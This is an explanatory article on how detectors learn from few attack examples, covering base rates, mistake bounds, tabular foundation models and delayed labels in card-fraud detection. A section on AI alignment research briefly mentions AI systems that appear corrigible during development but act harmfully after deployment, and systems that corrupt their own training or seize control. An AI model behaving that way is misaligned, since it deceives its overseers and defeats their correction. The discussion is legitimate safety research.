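# How well AI learns from few attacks in fraud detection, warfare and rapid-response defence

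## Why one example of an attack teaches a detector little

Banks, armies and software companies use machine learning to find attacks among many harmless events, such as a purchase on a stolen card among ordinary ones, a malicious program among ordinary files, or an incoming drone among birds and radio noise. A detector is a program that takes a description of an event and returns a score for how likely the event is to be an attack. Developers usually build one from past examples rather than from a written description of what an attack looks like. They collect past events, mark each one as attack or harmless, and run a training procedure that adjusts the detector until its scores fit the marks.

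Training a detector on past attacks suits card fraud, where a large issuer confirms thousands of cases a year and can absorb the loss from each. It suits surprise missile strikes much less. Such a strike may happen only once, in a form nobody has recorded, and do more damage than any later improvement in the detector could make up for. Much of the difference comes from the number of examples available.

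### Training and its terms

A labelled example is a past case whose true class someone has established, such as a payment that the cardholder disputed and the bank confirmed as fraud. During training, the procedure scores an example, compares the score with the label, and adjusts the program's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this with the next example, many thousands of times. Engineers hold back some labelled cases for testing, because a program can fit its training cases perfectly and still fail on new ones. A system is more sample-efficient if it needs fewer labelled examples to reach a given accuracy. A model that needs 500 confirmed frauds is ten times as sample-efficient as one that needs 5,000 to reach the same accuracy.

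Labels for attacks tend to arrive late and become outdated. Label delay is the time between an event and the discovery of its true class. A cardholder, for example, may notice a strange charge only when the monthly statement arrives. Labels become outdated through concept drift, a change over time in what attacks or normal behaviour look like, as when phishing emails stop imitating banks and start imitating parcel firms. According to *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models for Industrial Cyber-Physical Security*, operators of industrial control systems have few labelled attacks to train on, and attackers change their methods faster than the operators retrain their detectors.

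How useful a past attack is for training a detector also depends on the next attack. A variant uses the same method as an attack already seen, such as the same refund scam run through a different shop, while a novel attack uses a method the defender has no examples of.

Defenders who lack attack examples have two main options. Few-shot learning trains a model to recognise a new class from a handful of labelled examples, usually by drawing on earlier training. For example, a malware classifier that already covers hundreds of families might learn a new one from five samples. Anomaly detection uses no attack examples, but models normal behaviour and flags whatever differs. It might flag an accountant's login from a new country at four in the morning, which may be harmless if the accountant is on holiday.

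### One attack, a million rules

Suppose a bank records 20 yes/no attributes for each payment, such as whether the device is new, whether the delivery address differs from the billing address, and whether the payment fell on a weekend. One payment turns out to be fraud. The fraudster's method depends on three of the attributes, and the other 17 took their values by chance. The bank cannot tell from this one record which three matter.

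Any subset of the 20 attributes can serve as a rule that flags every payment matching the fraud on all the attributes in the subset. There are 2^20 (1,048,576) such rules, and all of them catch the known fraud. They range from a rule that uses all 20 attributes and flags only an exact repeat to one that uses none and flags every payment. Only one rule uses exactly the three attributes that the fraudster cannot do without, and a single record gives no reason to prefer it.

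Further attacks help quickly if they differ from one another. Suppose every new fraud shares the three necessary attributes and shares each of the other 17 by chance half the time. The bank keeps the strictest rule that fits every fraud so far, so it drops any attribute on which two frauds differ. An accidental attribute remains in the rule after k attacks only if every attack after the first has matched it, so the expected number remaining is 17/2^(k−1). The rule misses the next fraud if that fraud differs on any remaining accidental attribute. Each of the 17 has a 1/2^k chance of remaining and then differing, so the chance that the rule catches the next fraud is (1 − 1/2^k)^17.

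| Attacks seen | Accidental attributes still in the rule (expected) | Chance that the rule catches the next attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 1 in 131,072 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 4.3 | 10% |
| 4 | 2.1 | 33% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 77% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 94% |

With six attacks, the bank goes from a useless rule to a fairly good one. If there were twice as many accidental attributes, it would need just one more attack. Lack of variety is a much bigger problem. If one gang runs the same script six times, all 17 accidental attributes recur, and the bank learns no more from the six records than it did from the first.

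The bank also has millions of harmless payments, which shorten the list of possible rules. They show, for example, that flagging every weekend payment from a new device would stop many honest customers. But a rule that has never flagged an honest customer can still be wrong. Suppose each of the fraud's 20 attribute values appears in 1% of honest payments, independently of the others. Any three of these values then appear together in about one honest payment in a million. There are 1,140 possible sets of three, and about 420 of them will not appear in a file of a million harmless payments. Each of those 420 sets gives a rule that flags the fraud and none of the harmless payments in the file. Harmless payments can show that a combination is unusual among honest customers, but finding out whether the fraudster needs it takes more examples of fraud or an investigator who understands the scheme.

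### Rare attacks and false alarms

A rule that flags an innocent customer now and then may look excellent in a test and still be a nuisance in service, because attacks are rare. The base rate is the share of all cases that are attacks; one fraudulent payment in a thousand is a base rate of 0.1%. A false positive is a harmless case that the system flags as an attack, such as a traveller's train ticket that the bank declines. What the people who handle the alarms care about is precision, the share of alarms that turn out to be real. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on intrusion detection in industrial plants, gives the standard formula:

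precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are attacks, TP / (TP + FP), where TP is the number of attacks the detector flags and FP is the number of harmless cases it flags. If attacks make up a share b of all cases (the base rate), and the detector flags a share r of attacks and a share f of harmless cases (the false-positive rate), precision is rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

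If the base rate of fraud is 0.1%, a million payments include 1,000 frauds and 999,000 harmless payments. A detector that catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless payments will catch 800 frauds and raise 999 false alarms. Its precision is 800/1,799, or about 44%, so more than half the alarms are false. A bank can tolerate that, since a false alarm leads only to a text message and some irritation. If the base rate were one attack in a million, only about one of the same detector's alarms in 1,250 would be real, and the people answering them would soon stop believing them.

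Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusion in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that researchers still have no clear idea of how low the false-alarm rate has to be, but it can be calculated once the base rate is known. For half of all alarms to be real, the false-positive rate must be no higher than about the base rate times the share of attacks caught. In the example of one attack in a million, that is 0.8 in a million. Anomaly detection has particular trouble reaching such a low rate because a large population constantly produces strange but innocent behaviour.

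### Attacks that have not happened yet

If an event has never occurred in n independent trials, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of n trials without the event is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After fifty years without an attack, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is therefore still about 6%. This bound assumes that the years are alike and independent, which is not true if an enemy waits for a good moment to attack.

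The same arithmetic limits what a tester can establish about the detector itself. To demonstrate a false-positive rate below 0.8 in a million, the tester needs nearly four million harmless cases without one false alarm, and a large payment company has that many. But a detector that has caught six attacks out of six could, at the same level of confidence, still miss up to 39% of attacks drawn from the same source. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the approximation 3/n is too rough for so few trials.) A detector that has caught one attack out of one could miss up to 95%, so the tester learns almost nothing from that success about whether it will catch the next attack.

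### What prior knowledge can replace

People sometimes learn from one example because they already favour some rules over others. Suppose earlier frauds of other kinds have taught the bank that only six of the 20 attributes ever matter. One new fraud then leaves 2^6 = 64 possible rules instead of about a million. If the three necessary attributes are among the six, the strictest rule has a one in eight chance of catching the next fraud after one example. After three examples the chance is 67%, compared with 10% without the shortlist. If the new method depends on an attribute outside the shortlist, the bank cannot learn the right rule from any number of examples.

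The classic demonstration of one-shot learning, which is few-shot learning from a single example, dates from 2015 and uses handwriting. Brenden Lake and colleagues assembled Omniglot, a collection of characters from 50 writing systems, and tested how well people and programs could look at one image of an unfamiliar character and find the same character among 20 candidates. *The Omniglot challenge* (2019) reports that people got it wrong 4.5% of the time, Lake's program 3.3%, and an ordinary neural network trained on 964 other characters 13.5%. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains that Lake's program started with a set of primitive pen strokes and a general procedure for building characters from them, so it only had to work out from the image which strokes were used and how they were arranged. Neural networks without that knowledge took years to close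 the gap. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) lists prototypical networks, a well-known few-shot method, at 86.3% accuracy on the harder form of the task, where all the candidates come from one alphabet, compared with 95.5% for people.

Developers now supply most prior knowledge by pretraining a model on a large body of other data before using it for the task. The pretrained model can then use in-context learning, in which it receives labelled examples as part of its input and predicts new cases without further training. Large language models made this technique famous, and tabular foundation models apply it to tables, the format in which banks store payments and network operators store connection logs.

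The best known of them is TabPFN, short for Tabular Prior-data Fitted Network. To build it, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025, *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*) generated about 100 million artificial datasets. For each, their software drew up a random network of causes and effects, sent random noise through it, and picked some points in the network as columns and one as the label. Some networks had parts with no link to the label, so the tables included irrelevant columns, much like the 17 accidents in the bank's record. The researchers then hid some of the labels in every table and trained a single neural network to fill them in from the rest. Given a real table, TabPFN takes the labelled and unlabelled rows together and predicts the missing labels in one pass. It approximates p(y | x, D), the probability of label y for a new case x given the labelled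 examples D, averaged over all the mechanisms that could have produced D. A mechanism gets more weight if the artificial datasets contained many like it, so the bank's million rules would no longer start with equal weight.

Hollmann and colleagues found that, on test tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN with half the training examples did as well as the next best method with all of them. This is useful, but far from learning from one case. Later versions have mainly improved in the size of table they can handle. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the developer's own report on its newest model, the limit has risen from 1,000 rows in the first version to a million, and pretraining still uses only artificial data.

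Outside evidence comes from lending. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of TabPFN-3 on predicting which borrowers default. The researchers first used smaller and smaller samples from nine loan datasets, then reduced the number of defaulters in six. They compared TabPFN-3 with CatBoost, a strong conventional method that combines many decision trees. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

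| Test | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| 750 loans | 0.700 | 0.677 |
| 30,000 loans | 0.763 | 0.754 |
| 15% of borrowers default | 0.783 | 0.770 |
| 0.25% of borrowers default | 0.718 | 0.683 |

Pretraining helps most where data are scarce, but even there it helps less than having much more data. With 750 loans, the pretrained model beat CatBoost by 0.023, while training the same model on forty times as many loans raised its score by 0.063. Below a few hundred loans the results were noisy. Even the rarest defaults in the experiment are not very rare compared with serious attacks. The smallest of the six datasets covers 30,000 Taiwanese card accounts, of which 22.1% default, and cutting that rate to 0.25% still leaves about 59 defaulters to divide between training and testing. At that rate logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted attributes, scored 0.689, slightly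 better than CatBoost, probably because a rigid assumption about the form of the rule is a kind of prior knowledge.

Defaulting borrowers also differ from attackers because they do not study the lender's model and change their behaviour to get round it, which makes every method in the table look better than it would against attackers. *Beyond IID* (2026), a comparison of 11 models on 142 datasets, uses fraud to show why the choice of test matters. An analyst looking for frauds in last year's payments can train and test on random samples of that year, but one who wants to block next month's frauds has to train on earlier payments and test on later ones, because a random split would make the detector look better than it is. Baesens and colleagues used cross-validation, in which each part of one dataset serves in turn as the test set, and they call for future tests on later periods and at other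 institutions.

In *Beyond IID*, pretrained models matched or beat conventional methods on most datasets with up to 100,000 training rows, but they lagged where the test cases came from entities absent from the training data, such as a new hospital or country. Detectors routinely face new attackers, so this weakness matters for them. Several of the researchers also work on TabPFN, a pretrained model, so they had no motive to exaggerate the weakness. The comparison excluded every task with fewer than 100 training examples, so it doesn't show how these models perform with only one or three attacks to learn from.

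Prior knowledge can stand in for missing examples only if the record contains the attributes on which the attack depends. If the bank never stored device data, no amount of pretraining will produce a rule about devices. The pretraining must also have covered roughly the right kind of rules. Baesens and colleagues warn of negative transfer, in which the prior favours relationships that do not hold in the data at hand and makes predictions worse than those of a locally trained model. The choice of past cases to put in the input also matters when one class is very rare, as *Data Presentation Over Architecture* (2026) points out for credit risk.

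New cases have to come from the same process as the old ones, which is the most awkward requirement for defence. TabPFN's training builds in this requirement because one causal network generates both the visible and hidden labels in each artificial table. Hollmann and colleagues list drifting data among the problems for future work. When a fraudster switches methods after the bank blocks him, the process changes. The bank then needs examples of the new method, and someone loses money in each one.

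## What it costs to learn from losses

The amount a bank loses before it can block a new fraud method depends partly on how many examples its detector needs, but in a high-volume scheme, fraudsters also keep stealing while the bank waits for labels. If attacks are rare and very destructive, the first one causes nearly all of the loss.

### The loss before a block takes effect

Suppose fraudsters use a new method a times a day, and each fraud costs the bank c. The bank needs k labelled cases to build a rule that stops the method. After the kth fraud it waits d days for the last label, then takes r days to put the rule into service. The fraudsters carry on during those d + r days and commit another a × (d + r) frauds, so the total loss is

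loss = c × (k + a × (d + r))

Suppose fraudsters commit 200 frauds a day, each costing the bank $100. The bank needs 50 examples to learn from, cardholders take 30 days to report a fraud, and deployment takes one day. The bank loses $5,000 on the examples and $620,000 (200 × 31 × $100) while it waits for reports and deployment.

| Examples needed | Label delay | Frauds before the block | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
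| 50 | 30 days | 6,250 | $625,000 |
| 1 | 30 days | 6,201 | $620,100 |
| 50 | 2 days | 650 | $65,000 |
| 1 | 2 days | 601 | $60,100 |

Learning from one example instead of 50 saves $4,900, while getting labels in two days instead of 30 saves $560,000. Each day of delay costs as much as 200 extra examples. The formula assumes that every fraud succeeds until the rule goes live, that none succeeds afterwards, and that the rate of fraud stays constant. A gang that notices its method working may well speed up, which would make delay more expensive.

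An attack that does $10 billion of damage and happens about once in 20 years has a rate a of roughly 0.00014 a day. The defender can expect only about 0.004 further attacks in a 31-day wait, so the loss is close to c × k and depends heavily on sample efficiency. A detector that needs 50 examples would take a thousand years and $500 billion in losses to train, while one that needs a single example would take 20 years and $10 billion. Better learning can bring k down to 1 but not to 0, because a defender who learns only from its own losses has to suffer one before it can start. To do better, it needs information from elsewhere, such as general knowledge of how attacks work, intelligence about the enemy, simulated attacks or somebody else's loss.

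Attacks can also come in bursts even when their average rate is low. An enemy who finds a weakness may use it ten times in one night, and during that night *a* is high and the speed of the response matters again.

### How many mistakes a learner has to make

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, worked out how many mistakes a learner must make in the worst case. The learner receives cases one at a time, predicts yes or no for each, and immediately finds out whether it was right. An opponent may choose the cases and their order. Littlestone counted both false alarms and missed attacks over the whole sequence, so his bounds are upper limits on the number of attacks that get through.

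The simplest method he describes is the halving algorithm. The learner starts with a list of candidate rules, one of which is correct. For each case, it predicts the answer that most of the remaining rules give, then learns the true answer and removes every rule that was wrong. Each mistaken prediction removes at least half the list, so a learner that starts with N rules can make at most log2 N mistakes. A bank can form 1,048,576 rules from one fraud with 20 attributes, so the limit is 20 mistakes. If the bank knows that exactly three attributes matter, only 1,140 rules remain and the limit is 10.

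Keeping a full list of rules soon becomes impossible, since 1,000 attributes give 2^1000 of them. Littlestone's own algorithm, Winnow, instead stores one weight per attribute and adjusts the weights after each mistake. To learn a rule that flags a case when any of three attributes is present, it makes at most 61 mistakes with 1,000 attributes to choose from, and at most 121 with a million. Irrelevant attributes therefore add far fewer mistakes than their number suggests, provided the learner gets the correct answers promptly.

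Some rules can be learned with far fewer than log2 N mistakes. Suppose exactly one of a million possible payment descriptions is fraudulent. The learner lets everything through until it misses the fraud once, then blocks that description for good. It makes only one mistake, however many descriptions there are. Here a defender can learn from a single attack, but the rule it learns stops only exact repeats.

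Other sets of rules let an opponent force more mistakes. Suppose every payment above some limit is fraudulent and the limit has 1,024 possible values. The opponent sends a payment in the middle of the range and declares the learner's prediction wrong, whatever it is. Half the possible limits still fit that answer, so he can repeat this until he has forced ten mistakes. He never contradicts himself, because at least one limit fits all his answers. The Littlestone dimension of a set of rules is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force in this way. Littlestone proved that the best possible learner makes exactly that many in the worst case, though others named the quantity after him about two decades later, according to *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020). For the bank's million rules the dimension is 20, so the halving algorithm is as good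 as any. If the limit can be any real number between two amounts, the opponent can keep halving the range forever, so there is no finite bound on the number of mistakes.

Littlestone's result covers learners that do not randomise. Randomising can lower a learner's expected number of mistakes by at most half, because an opponent who also answers at random will make it err half the time at each step. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) gives the exact figure for randomised learners.

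Littlestone also notes that his bounds do not limit when the mistakes happen. An opponent can repeat one familiar case for years and then switch to cases the learner has not mastered. So a long run without errors may mean only that the difficult cases have not come up yet.

### Changing methods and late labels

These bounds assume that one fixed rule from the list is exactly right and that the learner is told the answer to each case before the next one arrives. Neither condition holds for long against a fraudster or an enemy army. Auer and Warmuth, in *Tracking the best disjunction*, call the unrestricted problem hopeless, because an opponent who follows no fixed rule can force a mistake on every case. They get useful bounds by letting the number of mistakes grow with how much the true rule shifts over time.

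When an opponent adopts a new method, the learner has to start its search again, because it may already have discarded the rule it now needs. If the learner kept a record, it makes fewer mistakes when the opponent returns to an old method. *A Unified Analysis of Dynamic Interactive Learning* (2022) quotes a bound for a target that moves among a small set of possibilities. With a million candidates and an opponent that uses only four of them, the bound is about 20 mistakes to find each one and about two for each later switch, plus an allowance for not knowing when the switches come. *Equipping Experts/Bandits with Long-term Memory* (2019) reaches a similar result for a wider range of problems and mentions intrusion detection as an application. Defenders therefore have good reason to keep old detection rules after an attack method falls out of use.

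Often no rule on the list is exactly right, because some honest payments look just like frauds. The learner can then only hope to do nearly as well as the best rule. *Model Theory and Machine Learning* (2018) reports that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than √(L × T / 8) extra mistakes over T cases, where L is the Littlestone dimension. With a dimension of 20 and a million payments, that is about 1,580 extra mistakes, compared with 20 in all when one rule is perfect.

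Late labels do the most harm when the opponent adapts. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) found that delay multiplies the learner's excess loss against an adversary but only adds to it when cases come from a fixed random process. If the mix of frauds stays the same whatever the bank does, the bank takes the extra losses from waiting for labels only once. But a gang can hold back its next method until the bank has blocked the last one, and then the bank takes those losses again with each new method. Five methods used this way would cost the bank in the earlier example about $3.1 million if labels take 30 days and $325,000 if they take two.

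*Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for problems where the learner sees only the result of the action it took. Under a fixed random process, the extra loss from delay depends on how many results are outstanding at once, much like the a × (d + r) term in the loss formula. Against an adversary, the extra loss grows for as long as the contest lasts.

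### Regret and ruin

The usual measure of success when no rule is perfect is regret, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed rule, chosen in hindsight. In symbols, after T cases,

regret = (sum of the learner's losses) − (sum of the losses of the best single rule)

Good algorithms keep regret to roughly √T. A learner with a regret of exactly √T has made 100 more errors than the best rule after 10,000 payments, or 1% of payments, and 1,000 more after a million, or 0.1%. The total keeps rising, but the average excess loss per payment shrinks towards zero. A bank that earns a little on every payment can absorb these losses indefinitely.

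The average is a poor guide if one of the losses can be huge. A single loss of $1 billion in ten million decisions averages $100 per decision, the same as losing $100 every time. In the first case, a company with $500 million in capital goes bankrupt and can't make the later decisions that would bring the average down. Regret bounds also grow in proportion to the largest possible loss, so a guarantee of no more than 1,000 excess errors is worth little if each could cost $1 billion. *Online Learning 3*, an Alignment Forum post about learning to avoid catastrophes, gives this growth as a reason why standard methods fail.

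In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue that the usual aim of a falling average loss "implicitly assumes catastrophe is impossible". Instead of adding up losses, they multiply together a program's chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, given that none has happened yet. The product is its chance of surviving the whole run. Suppose the risk on day t is 1/(t + 100), which falls from about 1% on the first day to 0.1% on day 900. The average risk falls throughout, but the chance of surviving all 900 days is only 10%.

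Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total extra risk, not the average, to approach zero as the run gets longer. Their program can query a mentor, such as a human supervisor, who shows it what to do. Even so, in the worst case, any program that queries the mentor in a shrinking share of steps, approaching zero, is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and makes the right action in each independent of the others. There are more sections than queries, so the program has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds a slight risk, but over a long run the risks add up to near certainty, even though the mentor would have been perfectly safe acting alone.

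A positive result is possible if an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, and if the mentor's behaviour comes from a learnable set of rules, such as one with a finite Littlestone dimension. The program follows an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar situations and queries the mentor when a situation is too different from those it has already asked about. Its extra risk and its share of queries approach zero, but slowly. If 20 numbers describe each situation, the bound on queries over T rounds grows as T^(81/82). Constants aside, that still allows queries in about 85% of the first million rounds. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) applies the same approach to programs whose actions can permanently change their surroundings.

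Both results depend on a mentor who knows the safe action. An analyst can often identify that action for a suspicious payment, but may be no better than the program at choosing one when nobody has seen that kind of attack before.

### Low and high stakes

In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano describes when good average performance is enough. He works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want from them. He calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions" and only the average over a long period matters. That period has to be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

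His formal version assumes that no single decision can change the outcome by more than ρ, and that the system makes ℓ decisions before its developers can retrain it on the results (he writes k for ℓ). The aim is to stay within about ρ × ℓ × √T of what a well-behaved system would have achieved over T decisions. This target is meaningful only if ρ × ℓ, the most damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. The nearest equivalent for the bank is c × a × (d + r), the $620,000 it loses while waiting. A large card issuer can absorb that sum, but a small shop with the same losses may close. The same attack can therefore be low-stakes for one defender and high-stakes for another that can't recover its losses, however much the system later improves.

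In a low-stakes setting, developers don't need to foresee every change in the cases the system will meet. When the cases change, the system performs badly for a while, the developers retrain it on the new ones, and the total loss from adapting stays small. Christiano admits that the mathematics behind this covers only a simple class of training problems, which excludes neural networks. He expects something similar to hold for them and says the experiments he knows of fit this, but he has no proof. His argument also requires that AI systems be unable to corrupt their own training or seize control before anyone can correct them.

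Decisions with low individual stakes can still add up to serious harm, because retraining corrects only the errors that somebody recognises. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps, yet it gets steadily worse because people do not understand the steps. Similarly, cardholders may never notice a fraudulent $2 charge. If nobody disputes it, the bank never gets a label, d is in effect infinite, and the losses continue without limit.

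Christiano treated the low-stakes problem separately because he thought it could be stated precisely, whereas he did not quite know how to formulate the problem of catastrophes. A later commenter on the post wrote that existing techniques mostly solve the low-stakes problem. Even if that is right, it does not cover cases where a single error would be catastrophic.

### Rehearsing a catastrophe

Christiano had already tried to model those cases in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016). He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once, and gives the example of a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. He judges a learner separately on its probability of causing a catastrophe and on how well it does its job if it causes none, so good average performance cannot make up for a catastrophe.

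Christiano's learner gets its examples before it acts in the real world. During training, it has access to an oracle, a person or system that judges whether a record of observations and actions, real or invented, is catastrophic. Before each real episode, the developers search all possible environments for one in which the learner fails, add the failure to the training data with a penalty, and search again until they find none. He argues that a competent learner will need only a limited number of such corrections. In the loss formula, it still needs k examples, but each one requires some computing time instead of a real disaster.

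The search is the hard part, because one payment with 20 yes/no attributes has about a million possible forms, and a sequence of ten such payments has 2^200, or about 10^60. Christiano suggests replacing the full search with adversarial training, in which a second program constructs situations intended to make the learner fail. The learner handles a real episode only after passing a set number of these tests in a row. A catastrophe that the second program misses can still happen in service. Christiano doubted that the method could work alone but hoped to combine it with others.

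When Christiano's essay reappeared on LessWrong in 2019, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, questioned whether developers need to train explicitly against catastrophes. He thought a corrigible system, roughly one that helps people keep control of it and correct it, would know enough to avoid catastrophes even if it was not very capable. Wei Dai replied that without such training a system might look corrigible during development and then do something harmful once in use, and Shah accepted this.

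Shah also objected to Christiano's assumption that some way of behaving never leads to catastrophe, whatever happens in the world. He argued that if anything can happen and the oracle judges only by results, some environments produce a disaster no matter how the system acts. A commenter, rmoehn, pointed out that Christiano's oracle also sees the actions, and that it should call a record catastrophic only if the system made a terrible decision in circumstances it could reasonably have been expected to handle. Shah answered that the method then covers only foreseeable catastrophes. He added that the essay should have made clear how much the method requires of the oracle, and rmoehn agreed.

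Shah's point matters a good deal for defence, because an air force can rehearse against every kind of raid its planners think of and still lose its aircraft to one they did not. *Online Learning 2*, the post before *Online Learning 3* in the same series, describes a similar difficulty mathematically. It sets out conditions under which a system can learn to avoid catastrophes, including a training phase in which failures do no harm and an initial guess about where the catastrophes lie, which must be at least partly right. The post calls these conditions very tricky to meet. War games and simulated intrusions can provide the harmless failures, but the initial guess has to come from people who understand how an enemy might attack.

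## Card fraud: learning from labels that arrive late

Card fraud is close to Christiano's low-stakes setting. Most of the loss from a new fraud method occurs while the card issuer waits for labels, which take much longer to arrive for payments that the issuer's detector has not flagged.

For a long time, most papers on fraud detection ignored this difference and assumed that the issuer learns the true class of every payment by the next day. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues instead simulated how labels reach a working system. The same five researchers, including one from the payment company Worldline, extended the work in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017). Researchers studying late fraud labels still build on these two papers.

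### One payment, from purchase to label

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy a €300 phone online. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe five layers of control in a system like the one their industrial partner runs, and the fastest layers run first. A server at the card issuer takes a few milliseconds to check that the card is active and that the balance covers the purchase. The request is then checked against blocking rules, which investigators write by hand to refuse obvious frauds. The real rules are secret, but a realistic one would deny any internet payment made through an unsecured website. They use only the details of the request, not the cardholder's history, and they stop one payment without cancelling the card. The issuer may never learn whether a payment it refused was fraudulent.

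The phone purchase breaks none of these rules, so the issuer authorises it. The system then adds information about the cardholder, such as her average spending, the number of purchases she has made that day and where she made the last one. Scoring rules, which investigators also write by hand, use this information to give the payment a fraud score. One rule might give a score of 0.95 to any purchase made less than an hour after one on a different continent. A classifier also estimates the probability of fraud from all the attributes together. Investigators can add a scoring rule as soon as they understand a new method of fraud, but the classifier changes only when the issuer retrains it.

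A high score produces an alert. An investigator calls the cardholder, who says she never bought a phone. The investigator labels the payment as fraud, blocks the card and checks its other recent payments, so one call can produce several labels, including some for payments that raised no alert. The thief keeps the phone but can't use the card again, and the issuer has its labels the same day.

If a fraudulent payment scores too low for an alert, the issuer doesn't find out until the cardholder reads her statement and disputes the charge. That may take weeks, and the paperwork adds to the delay. If she never notices, the issuer assumes after a fixed period, perhaps a month, that the payment was genuine, and the classifier trains on a fraud labelled as genuine. The issuer retrains the classifier once a day, in the evening, when enough new labels have come in.

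### Two kinds of labels

The main dataset in the 2015 study averaged about 160,000 payments a day, about 304 of them fraudulent. The researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 alerts a day, so even a perfect detector would have received prompt labels for only about a third of the frauds. They ranked each day's payments by fraud score, sent the top 100 to the investigators, and measured alert precision, the share of those 100 that turned out to be fraud.

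In the simulation, the labels for all other payments arrived after exactly seven days. On any day, the system therefore had 700 labels from the past week's alerts and roughly 2.6 million late labels from the 16 days before that. More than half of the payments labelled through alerts were frauds, compared with only about one in 500 of those with late labels.

An obvious approach is to pool all the labels and train one classifier. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead trained one classifier on the alert labels and another on the late labels, then averaged the two scores:

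combined score = (score from alert labels + score from late labels) / 2

Every classifier was a random forest that averaged the predictions of 100 decision trees. For the late labels, each tree was trained on all the frauds and an equal number of randomly chosen genuine payments, so that genuine payments would not far outnumber frauds.

The combined detector reached an alert precision of 69.7% in the 2013 data, compared with 56.3% for the pooled classifier. In 44 days of data from 2014, the figures were 65.7% and 55.9%. With the combined detector, the investigators would have found 10 to 13 more frauds a day from the same 100 checks.

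The 2017 study repeated the comparison on over 75 million online payments by European cardholders. The data cover 432 days between September 2013 and May 2015, although the abstract gives the period as three years. This time the alert labels included every recent payment on the cards that investigators checked, and the alert classifier used 15 days of these labels instead of seven. The study also added an ideal classifier that received the correct label for every payment of the past week without delay, which no real issuer could obtain. The table gives alert precision.

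| Labels used for training | 2015 study, 2013 data | 2017 study, 2013 data | 2017 study, 2014–15 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late labels only | 54% | 50% | 57% |
| Both kinds, pooled | 56% | 54% | 61% |
| Alert labels only | 61% | 73% | 73% |
| Both kinds, separate classifiers averaged | 70% | 75% | 77% |
| All labels, without delay | – | 58% | 63% |

The pooled classifier did poorly because the alert labels had almost no influence on it. In the 2015 study, they made up fewer than one in 3,000 of the pooled labels. Averaging two separate scores gives the alert labels half the weight, however few there are. The researchers tried choosing the best weight for each day in hindsight, but this improved the results very little.

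The ideal classifier gives a rough measure of how much the delay lowers precision. It trained on about as many payments as the classifier that had only late labels, but its payments were a week more recent, and its precision was six to eight points higher. It still did worse than a classifier that had only alert labels. In the 2015 study, the alert classifier trained on 700 payments, about 430 of them frauds, and did better than the late-label classifier, which had about 4,900 frauds. A modest number of recent examples close to the decision the system has to make can therefore help more than a much larger number of older, mostly irrelevant ones.

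The alert classifier has an advantage only at the top of the list. Its AUC, which measures how well a model ranks all payments, was 0.87 in the 2014–15 data, compared with 0.94 for the late-label classifier and 0.96 for the ideal classifier. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues conclude that alert labels help to separate real frauds from payments that merely look like them, while late labels help to separate suspicious payments from ordinary ones.

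Alert precision also overstates how productive the investigators' work is, because thieves often use one card several times. When the researchers counted each card once in the 2014–15 data, the combined detector found 37 compromised cards in every 100 checked, so the other 63 cardholders would have received an unnecessary call. The pooled classifier found 25 in every 100. Performance also varied widely from day to day. It peaked in February 2015, the month with the most compromised cards, as would be expected because precision tends to rise when fraud is more common.

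A longer wait for late labels did little harm if the system kept more alert labels. With a 15-day delay and 30 days of alerts, the combined detector found 38 compromised cards in every 100. Hiring more investigators also helped. In the 2013 data, 100 checks a day found 40% of the compromised cards that could have been found with that many checks, and 300 checks a day found 48%.

### When fraud changes

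Both studies tested what happens when payments change abruptly. The 2015 study joined a month of data from 2013 to a month from 2014, so the data jumped from one year to the next overnight. The table shows alert precision in the months before and after the join.

| Months joined | Pooled classifier | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013 and August 2014 | 33%, then 57% | 60%, then 71% |
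| October 2013 and September 2014 | 76%, then 39% | 79%, then 59% |
| November 2013 and August 2014 | 64%, then 55% | 77%, then 68% |

The combined detector was more precise than the pooled classifier before and after every join, but it is less clear whether it also adapted better. It lost about half as much precision as the pooled classifier when October was followed by September, but both lost nine points when November was followed by August. Both improved in the remaining pair, presumably because the frauds of August 2014 were easier to catch. The 2017 study used ten such joins and found that the share of checked cards that were compromised fell by 7.7% for the combined detector and by 12.5% for a classifier trained only on late labels.

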